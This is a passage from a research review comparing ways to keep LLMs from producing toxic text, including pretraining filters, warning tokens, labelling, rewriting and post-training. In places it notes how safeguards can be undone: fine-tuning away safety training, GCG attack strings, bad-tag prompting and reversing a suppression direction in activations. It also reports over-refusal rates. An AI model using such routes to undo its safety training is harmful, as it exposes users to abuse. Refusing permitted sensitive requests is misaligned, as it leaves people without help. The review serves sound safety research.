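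The experiment explains why toxic behaviour could return, but it doesn't show how easily that happens by accident, because it used a deliberate edit to a small model from 2019.

Li and colleagues, who share a co-author with this study, took the finding as a reason to keep toxic text in the pretraining data. But it could equally be a reason to filter that text out, so that the model doesn't acquire those units in the first place.

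Which conclusion is better depends partly on how often the correction fails. If it fails in a share q of uses, and the model then behaves like its base version, average toxicity is

(1 − q) × toxicity after correction + q × toxicity of the base model.

Based on the DPO scores that Li and colleagues report, the model trained on clean data does better than the one trained with 10% 4chan text only if q is above about 53% on RealToxicityPrompts or 58% on ToxiGen. For a company that runs its own chatbot, q should be well below both thresholds. When someone downloads a model to strip out its safety training, q is close to 1 and filtering is the only protection left.

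### Relapse after harmless fine-tuning

People also remove safety training without meaning to. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a business's documents or on mathematics problems can make it comply with requests it used to refuse. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pretraining data affect how much of a model's safety remains after such fine-tuning.

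The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. One model received treated harmful text from the start. The others began on data that a safety classifier had approved and received the treated text after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. To treat the text, the researchers rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some versions, they also scattered a special warning token through harmful text.

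The model that never received it represents the plain strategy of filtering first and post-training afterwards. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests at each stage.

With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe of the base models. After instruction tuning, it was still less safe than the models that had received treated text from the middle of pretraining. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the safest model was the one that had started on treated text about 20% of the way through pretraining. The paper's abstract gives the best starting range as 20% to 60%, but in one of its charts starting at 0% or 20% did best, so only the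 20% start did well throughout.

The best time to introduce the warning token changed when Sam and colleagues used it to steer the model as it generated text. Their method, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the warning token. It worked best for models that had seen the token from the start of pretraining, including after the mathematics fine-tuning. Those models also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their activations, which suggests that they had learned a fairly precise meaning for the token.

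SafeBeam resisted GCG, an automated search for strings that make a model comply, better with a start at 20% or 60% than at either extreme. Under ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted these attacks.

#### Costs of the different timings

Treating harmful text did not make the models less capable. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Treated text starts | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of the other five |
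|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| At 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 48.2 |
| At 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 47.5 |
| Never | 36.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 48.4 |

The model trained only on safe data scores about a point lower on average than the one that saw treated text from the start. The whole gap comes from two tests, mostly from TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. On the other five, the safe-only model did slightly better than the rest. The TriviaQA result might be due to lost facts, since a filter that deletes a page about a poisoning also deletes the facts on it, while a rewritten version can keep them. But if so, the model that started seeing treated text at 60% should have recovered some of those facts, and it did not.

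Over-refusal changed little. With ordinary generation, models that started receiving the treated text at 0% or 20% of pretraining answered slightly more of the harmless requests. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

#### What the timing study leaves open

None of the four settings used raw harmful text, so the study doesn't show whether filtering is better or worse than doing nothing. It shows only that a filtered model did worse than models also trained on harmful text in a treated form. The filtered model's pretraining data also contained no refusals, so its weakness could come from lacking those examples rather than from lacking knowledge of harm. A run that added the refusals but not the rewritten passages would help separate these explanations.

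Models that start on treated text earlier also see more of it in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more treated text did not consistently make a model safer. This is true under ordinary generation, where starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining often produced a safer model than starting at 0%. The error bands on their attack results appear to reflect repeated sampling from one model, not repeated pretraining, so a second set of training runs might favour a different start.

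The tests mostly measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to commit a crime. Only some of these requests involve hate speech. A model could become worse at refusing them without becoming any ruder.

### Removing medical text token by token

Rathi and Radford provide the most detailed evidence that a developer can filter the pretraining data and still control the model later. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show real ability with weapons. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

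A document filter has trouble removing medical text because that text is spread thinly across the web. In the educational pages studied, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting those documents removes a lot of ordinary text and leaves medical sentences scattered through the rest.

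The alternative is to filter individual tokens, which the researchers did in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's context but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they are missing from the context too.

To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. They selected 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This way, the label covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" could be about medicine or computing.

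#### Precision and scale

To compare the two kinds of filter, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. When both filters damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering always damaged biology prediction less.

They then measured how the effect changes with size, using

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text.

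At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical papers as well as the model trained with token removal while using less than 1/7,000 of its training compute. The slowdown grew with model size for every type of filter, because filtered models gain less medical ability from extra compute than unfiltered ones do.

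The models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. They answered common health questions correctly 10 or 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). Their wrong answers included blaming botulism on bullying and social media, and explaining that a cold is a lack of heat.

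Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. This does not contradict the timing study by Sam and colleagues, because their late-start models had first trained on safe data rather than unfiltered text.

#### How hard the knowledge is to restore

Rathi and Radford then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on medical papers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an unfiltered model this way after it had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal representations of a chosen subject.

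The unlearned model looked safer at first because its loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but this loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning. At the largest size, the unlearned model matched the untouched baseline with a thirteenth of the data that the token-removal model needed. This would be expected if unlearning only hides knowledge that filtering keeps a model from learning, and it is the best evidence that fine-tuning has less to restore in a filtered model.

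Filtering has a smaller advantage over unlearning when it removes whole documents, as developers normally do with toxic text. A model trained with document filtering needed only one and a half times as much data as the unlearned model to regain the knowledge. The experiment doesn't compare filtering with DPO or refusal training. It also measures how models regain knowledge when they are trained on it again, and learning to produce an insult takes far less instruction than learning to make a diagnosis.

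### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse only health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did. They present this as surprising because it is natural to assume that a model needs knowledge of a subject before it can be trained how to respond to it.

The result is narrower than their claim that token filtering makes alignment easier, because loss masking, the other form of token filtering, led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. This difference suggests that removal worked by making medical terms unfamiliar. A model trained with removal has never read these terms, so it can easily learn to refuse questions that look unlike its training data, whereas a model trained with masking has read them many times.

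Document filtering did badly in this test, but less so when the researchers trained the model to refuse with a single token instead of a full sentence. The filtered model then refused few ordinary questions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. The failure therefore depends partly on the form of the refusal, and it is not enough to conclude that document filtering makes a model uncontrollable.

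#### Knowledge and manner

The medical results do not necessarily contradict the finding that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognize it, because medicine is mostly a body of knowledge, while toxicity depends partly on how something is said. For example, "People like you always end up here" could welcome someone to a chess club or insult an immigrant, and no single word distinguishes the two. If a filter removed the tokens of every such insult, the same words would still appear in friendlier sentences elsewhere in the training data.

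Refusing whatever looks unfamiliar would therefore work for only some toxic language. It might work for rare slurs because, as with medical terms, a filter could remove nearly every occurrence. But the model would then probably treat someone who wants to insult a neighbour with a slur the same as someone who has just been called the slur and asks what it means. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar weakness in their own models, since filtering does not allow fine control within the removed subject.

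That hardly matters for dangerous knowledge, because a developer may be content for the model to refuse everything about nerve agents. But a chatbot that refused everything about racism would be much less useful, and it would not help the people most likely to ask about it.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A developer can remove a body of facts and still teach the model to decline questions about it. But a model probably needs examples of both harmful and safe text to make fine distinctions about tone and intent. The timing study supports this, since the models that had seen labelled harmful text from the start were the best at separating it from safe text. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to repeat the token filtering and refusal training with hate speech instead of medicine.

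Token filtering would also need good labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In large models, a stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but also removed more harmless text. Toxicity labels are much less reliable than labels for medical text, because people disagree far more about what is toxic than about what is medical.

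#### Why one stage does not replace the other

Filtering and post-training protect against different failures. Rathi and Radford point out that O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, whereas post-training safeguards could stop this. Similarly, a user could paste in an abusive thread and ask for the next reply. A filtered model can copy the thread's tone, so the developer still needs to train it not to.

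Filtering still has an effect if someone removes the post-training, which is why Rathi and Radford recommend using both. They also suggest that a company could release a filtered model to the public and keep a fully capable version for approved users, made by training the filtered model further on the missing text. For toxic language, that would mean a filtered chatbot for the public and an unfiltered model for moderators. This arrangement would not help speakers of a minority dialect, because they would presumably be using the filtered chatbot.

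### What post-training can repair

Researchers have partly tested whether post-training can restore what a model loses when its pretraining data is filtered, but they have rarely used models whose data was filtered for toxicity.

| Loss | Possible repair | What researchers have tested | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Labelled examples | Longpre and colleagues gave every model the same labelled examples, and the filtered ones still did worse | Whether more examples would close the gap |
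| Recognition | A written policy | Developers build moderation tools this way | Whether a filtered base model applies a policy as well as an unfiltered one |
| Dialect coverage | Further training on dialect text | *DiaLLM* adapted models to several varieties of English | Whether this makes up for what a toxicity filter removed |
| Factual knowledge | Further training on the missing subject | Rathi and Radford restored medical prediction, at a cost that depended on the filter | Whether the same holds for knowledge scattered across toxic pages |

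Labelled examples clearly help detectors. Vidgen and colleagues made theirs much more accurate by also training it on texts that had fooled earlier versions. A filtered model could probably gain from the same kind of training, but so could an unfiltered one, so the gap between them might remain as both improve. The gap would matter less in practice if both became accurate enough to use.

A written policy can tell the model that a forum allows swearing but not attacks on a religion. It can also help the model recognize an implied insult, if the model can work out the implication. But no policy can list every coded expression, and a model that has never encountered a particular code has nothing to reason from. Filtering probably does the most lasting damage to the recognition of coded expressions, because the codes change and the developer has to keep collecting new examples.

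Coverage should be easier to repair in principle, since nobody objects to harmless text in African American English, but finding enough of it is difficult. A developer who searches for dialect text with the same biased tools will miss what the filter missed, and some of what the tools find will be song lyrics and search terms. The developer also has to add this text before detoxifying the model further, or check coverage again afterwards, because detoxification can harm coverage.

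The medical experiment shows that the more thoroughly a filter removes a subject, the more training it takes to bring the subject back. A filter that reliably protects a published model against misuse therefore also makes the model harder for its own developer to correct. A developer who trains the model on large amounts of abuse so that it can recognize abuse again may also restore its ability to generate toxic text. Training on labels alone carries less of that risk, because the model learns to classify text rather than continue it.

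### What developers do now

Most leading companies filter their pretraining data to some extent and then train the model to behave safely. Rathi and Radford cite reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that basic filtering is standard. It is usually impossible to tell how strict these filters are. *Apertus* is an exception because its developers said they removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each language.

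Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example of the combined approach. The company pretrained Beam, a large model with published parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its developers removed sensitive personal information and sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the corpus. They also recorded how many blocked words each web page contained and whether its address was on the UT1 lists, which schools use to block websites.

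The report's single paragraph on safety filtering doesn't give thresholds, the share of text removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model. It also doesn't mention hate speech or dialects, so it is unclear whether Beam's filter targeted toxicity in the usual sense or mainly pornography. Reflection AI says future filtering will target individual harms.

The company describes the post-training in far more detail. It trained a separate copy of the base model for safety, then transferred what this copy had learned to the final model. In the first stage, another model received a written safety policy and drafted reasoning and answers to difficult requests. A judge model discarded drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The safety model then trained on the remaining drafts without seeing the policy, so that it would have to learn the principles from the examples. These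 examples made up only 1.6% of its fine-tuning data.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer and a judge scores it. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, as did helping with a harmful one. This stage increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but it still reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The transfer to the final model reversed part of both changes.

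The company tested the finished model on conversations that people had written for the purpose, about half of them adversarial.

| Type of request | Desired response | Share with the desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Help | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Help | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an ambiguous or innocent framing | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

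Beam refused or redirected 89.5% of harmful requests involving hate speech and harassment, close to its average of 88.9% across all types of harm.

The errors on permissible requests matter as much. Beam failed to help with nearly three in ten of the sensitive ones and about one in eight of the clearly harmless ones. The scoring is deliberately strict, so useful advice on a different goal counts as a failure. But questions about slurs, reclaimed language or an abusive relationship are likely to count as sensitive, and the people asking them often belong to the groups whose text the filters remove.

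With the same data and method, enlarging the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut wrongful refusals by 48.7% in an early version of the test, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Model size may therefore explain some of the improvement that one might otherwise credit to better data.

These figures don't show what the filter contributed, because Beam was both filtered and post-trained, and there is no unfiltered Beam that went through the same post-training. Reflection AI could make this comparison on a smaller scale. It tests changes to its pretraining recipe on a series of smaller models, which it used to choose its quality classifier and to decide how often to repeat the best web pages. The report gives detailed results for those decisions. Testing the safety filter on the same series, and then giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training,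 would answer much of what is still unknown about combining filtering with post-training.

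## Labelling, rewriting or cutting less instead of deleting documents

Several research groups have tried to keep more of the text that filters delete by labelling toxic text, rewriting it, or targeting only the pages or words that cause harm. In direct comparisons, two of these methods reduced toxic output more than ordinary filtering did. But the groups rarely tested how well their models recognise toxic text, and almost nothing is known about how these methods affect dialects.

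### Labelling toxic sentences

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile with the open-source toxicity classifier Detoxify, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of almost every sentence. The model still learns to predict the bad sentences, but it also learns that they follow a bad tag. To generate text, the developer starts the model with a good tag and stops it from producing the bad one.

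The researchers compared this tagged model with a standard one and a filtered one, each with 124 million parameters. For the filtered model, they deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest, so that all three models trained on the same number of tokens. When the models wrote without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, a drop of 92%. The filtered model's score was between the two.

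The tagged model was also more resistant to attack. Another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke abuse, each round building on the ones that had worked best so far. After ten rounds, the most effective prompt drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the tagged one. The attacks were still improving when the experiment ended.

Tagging's advantage over filtering is less clear for general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the standard model scored 72.1, the tagged model 71.4 and the filtered model 71.0. Scores varied by about half a point or more between repeated fine-tuning runs, so the tagged and filtered models are practically tied. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged model did slightly better than the standard one, while the filtered model did worse.

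Korbak and colleagues did not test whether the tagged model recognizes toxic text, but in principle it has the information to do so. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sentence is bad are

p(bad | sentence) / p(good | sentence) = [p(bad) / p(good)] × [p(sentence | bad) / p(sentence | good)].

Suppose one sentence in ten has a bad tag, and the model assigns a particular sentence ten times the probability after a bad tag that it does after a good one. The odds that the sentence is bad are then 1/9 × 10, or about 1.1, which is a probability of 53%. A filtered model doesn't allow this comparison. However, the tags come from Detoxify, so a detector built this way would reproduce Detoxify's mistakes.

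Those mistakes could also harm coverage, though nobody measured this. The researchers set the cut-off at a toxicity probability of only 0.00056, so the bad tag probably covered many harmless sentences. If Detoxify gives higher scores to a dialect, most sentences in that dialect will carry the bad tag, and a model that always starts from the good tag will treat the dialect as unlikely even though it has learned it.

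The tag can also be used to steer the model toward toxic text, since anyone who downloads the parameters can begin a prompt with the bad tag.

### Scores, instructions and warning tokens

Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labelled texts in ordinary words instead of special tags. Their first method, MEDA, added each text's Perspective score, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The second, INST, put a sentence before the text stating whether it was toxic. At generation time, the developer prompts the model with a score of zero or with the sentence for non-toxic text.

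MEDA and INST, the two labelling methods that Li and colleagues later used as baselines, reduced the probability of toxic output by 54% and 61% respectively. Prabhumoye and colleagues report no loss on five standard language tasks or on four bias-detection tasks. The bias-detection result is the closest thing to a recognition test in the early research on labelling, and it suggests that labels can reduce toxic generation without the loss that filtering causes.

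More recent methods change what the label describes and where it goes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with their web addresses, which requires no toxicity classifier. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic, and the reduction was larger than in a model trained without addresses. This method avoids a classifier's bias against particular words, but it steers the model towards writing like Wikipedia, which contains little dialect or slang.

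*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes the warning token whose timing Sam and colleagues later studied. The developers insert it at random positions in unsafe passages, in amounts equal to 5% of the passage's length. Whereas a tag at the start of a sentence signals what is coming, the model has to predict a warning token in the middle from the text before it, which gives it practice at detecting harmful text while processing it. This may explain the clean separation of safe and harmful text that Sam and colleagues found after early exposure to the token.

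*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) directly addresses the trade-off between recognizing toxic text and generating it. The researchers continued training a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The training procedure treated high-risk tokens differently from the rest. Because the starting model had seen very little toxic text, the experiment can show what a model gains from documents that a real filter removed. This is closer to the choice a developer faces than adding 4chan posts to the training data would be.

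### Rewriting toxic passages

A developer could also remove the abuse from a message and keep the rest. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in three steps.

First, they prompt a language model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite a toxic text in acceptable terms. Second, a smaller model that they have trained on hateful text runs alongside it. At each token, the system measures the difference δ between the two models' predictions and converts it to a strength

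α = ln(1 + δ) / [1 + ln(1 + δ)],

which lies between 0 and 1. The system then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most, relative to the rewriting model. A larger α means that it suppresses more tokens and suppresses each of them harder. Third, the system produces 18 versions of the text and picks the one with the best balance of low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

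The researchers fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then measured the share of ToxiGen prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Detoxify. The table gives the results for the types of hatred that the rewritten texts covered.

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Perplexity of output, before | Perplexity of output, after |
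|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 10.7 | 25.0 |

The drop from 42% to 18% that the paper's abstract gives for GPT2-XL is measured against the best competing methods, not the original model. One of these methods, *UniDetox* (2025), generates new text by contrasting a normal model with a toxic one, instead of rewriting existing text.

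The reduction is large, but the models' output also became less varied and harder to predict, and Falcon's MMLU score fell by over 4 points.

The special decoding step may also matter less than the paper suggests. With the three larger models, text from a plain rewriting prompt lowered the share to between 18% and 25%. For Llama 2, an older form of contrastive decoding lowered it to 15%, slightly better than the new method, with a smaller drop in MMLU score.

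Shao and colleagues used at most 164,000 tokens of rewritten text to train models that had already been pretrained on unaltered web text. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether rewriting stops models from learning toxic language in pretraining, although the paper presents the method that way and its title implies it. The method instead corrects models after pretraining, much like the further training on non-toxic comments that Xu and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on 640 ordinary polite texts would have shown how much of the improvement depends on rewriting.

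Using the method on a whole corpus would take a lot of compute. Rewriting 2% of a corpus the size of C4, with 18 versions of each text, would require generating about 56 billion tokens.

### Whether rewriting removes the examples needed for recognition

Rewriting probably removes many of the examples that teach a model to recognise hate speech. The hateful texts came from the collection by Vidgen and colleagues that also supplies the DynaHate recognition tests. The collection pairs hateful texts with harmless ones, which teaches a classifier by contrast, and a developer who replaces each hateful text with a polite version loses the hateful half of each pair.

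The published examples show a second problem. In one, the system replaced an antisemitic slur but kept the conspiracy theory, producing "the Jews have taken control". A model trained on such text may learn to treat the claim as normal, and the toxicity classifier will not catch the text if it mainly reacts to slurs. In another example, the system turned a complaint about foreigners into a statement that they are no bother.

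Some rewrites also removed the identity of the people described. A threat to stab a Muslim family became a vague wish to "intervene harshly" against a family, and a remark about noisy Black women lost the word "black". The researchers found that "toxic" word stems appeared 40% less often in the fine-tuned model's output, falling from 38 to 23 per thousand tokens. But their list of stems comes from the most distinctive words in the hateful texts, which include "gay", "black" and "jews", as well as "love" and "good". Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer mentions of minorities.

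A developer might avoid some of this by keeping the original next to the rewrite and labelling both. Another option is to rewrite text as Sam and colleagues did, explaining why the original was harmful instead of presenting it as polite. Neither they nor Shao and colleagues compared how well models recognize hate speech when the harmful text in their training data is kept, deleted or rewritten.

### Separating a harmful topic from harmful intent

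Many of the pages that ordinary filters wrongly flag discuss abuse without being abusive. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic" for each of five kinds of harm. For example, a history of race riots is topical, while a page that promotes racial hatred is toxic. A developer would delete only the toxic pages.

The researchers wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4 Omni and compared the model's decisions with those of two experts on 491 web pages. With this prompt, GPT-4 Omni had an F1 score of 0.83 for toxic pages overall, compared with 0.63 for Perspective. Perspective was nearly as precise but found only 51% of the toxic pages, while GPT-4 Omni found 79%.

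The prompt did much worse on hate and violence, the category closest to what toxicity filters target. It found 61% of those pages, and 27% of the ones it flagged were wrong, though the sample contained only 43 toxic pages in this category. The researchers blame pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, which the method was designed to distinguish from toxic pages.

Running GPT-4 Omni on a whole corpus would cost too much, so the researchers used its labels on 253,000 pages to train a small classifier, HarmFormer. HarmFormer scored 0.85 overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence, and it found 44% of the toxic pages in that category. The test labels also came from prompting GPT-4 Omni rather than from people, so these figures measure how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4 Omni's labels. HarmFormer also processes only 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a book chapter.

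These errors matter because topical pages are much more common than toxic ones. According to the prompt, 2.8% of C4's pages discuss hate and violence and 0.3% promote them. A filter that caught 61% of the toxic pages and mistook one in ten topical pages for toxic would delete 0.18% of the corpus correctly and 0.28% by mistake. A filter that removed everything on the topic would do far worse, since about nine in ten of the pages it deleted would be topical rather than toxic.

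Keeping topical text should preserve health advice, court reports and history. It might also help a model recognise toxic language, because a page that quotes a slur and explains why it is offensive may teach the model more than the slur alone. But a filter that accurately removes toxic pages also removes raw examples of toxic language. Mendu and colleagues leave training a language model on the filtered data to future work, and they did not test the classifier on dialects.

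### Penalizing the tokens that contribute most

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of documents, but they chose the tokens by topic, which works poorly for abuse made of everyday words. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) chose tokens by their estimated effect on the model's behaviour.

They use influence functions, a mathematical method for estimating how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. They collect toxic and harmless continuations of prompts and compute the average gradient for each set, meaning the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make those continuations more likely. The score of a training token is then

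score = −(g(toxic) − g(harmless)) · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(token),

where H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A high score means that more weight on the token would make toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless gradient keeps common words and punctuation from dominating the list.

The researchers start with the top 1% of tokens, add the neighbours of each one, and stop at 2% of the corpus. They don't delete these tokens. The model still reads them as context, but the training objective changes to

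loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens),

so training makes the selected tokens less likely. Korbak and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on whole sentences. It made their model the hardest to provoke, but its GLUE score fell from 72.1 to 68.8.

Coalson and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. The table gives the results for a billion-parameter model. RAD uses a second model to steer the choice of each token.

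| Method | RealToxicityPrompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity on clean web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word-list filter | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | Not reported | 52.2% |
| Token penalty | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

The penalty reduced toxic output far more than either filter, but it also did the most damage to general language ability. Applying the penalty in further training after normal pretraining did less damage. Perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, and toxic output still fell by a factor of at least 3.9. The penalty also reduced implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, according to a separate classifier.

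In this experiment, the researchers replaced the documents that each of the two filters deleted with clean text, so the filtered models had as much data as the others. Their LAMBADA accuracy still fell slightly for both filters and all four models tested, which a shortage of text can't explain. However, the differences were under 2 points, and perplexity did not get worse.

Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor with a billion-parameter model, or 7.5 hours with a smaller model and faster arithmetic. Which scoring model was used made little difference to the result. If scoring time grows in proportion to the data, the faster version would take about 58 days on one processor to score the 185 billion tokens on which Longpre and colleagues trained each of their models.

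Coalson and colleagues argue that their model, unlike one corrected with DPO, never learns toxic representations, but their own test suggests something weaker. They found a direction in the model's activations that suppresses toxic output, and reversing it raised the share of prompts with toxic continuations to 100%. The model could evidently still write text that Detoxify classifies as toxic, and someone with its parameters could make it do so.

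The same direction separates toxic prompts from harmless ones, so the model may still recognize abuse, though the main experiments don't test this. Training a model to assign low probability to certain words could make it worse at understanding them, and if the selected 2% includes many identity words, coverage would get worse too.

### What researchers have measured

Coverage would be the easiest missing measurement to add for any of these models that still exist, because measuring loss on dialect text requires no new training. The table lists changes relative to a model without the method.

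| Method | Toxic generation | Recognition | General tasks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tags (Korbak and colleagues) | Average score down 92% | Not tested | GLUE down 0.7 points, possibly chance | Not tested |
| Scores or instructions (Prabhumoye and colleagues) | Probability down 54% or 61% | No loss on four bias-detection tasks | No loss on five tasks | Not tested |
| Rewriting (Shao and colleagues) | Toxic prompts down from 54–79% to 13–18% | Not tested | MMLU down 1 to 4 points | Not tested |
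| Separating topic from intent (Mendu and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Token penalty, billion-parameter model (Coalson and colleagues) | Toxic prompts down from 59% to 6.5% | Not tested in the main experiments | LAMBADA down 4.5 points | Not tested in the main experiments |
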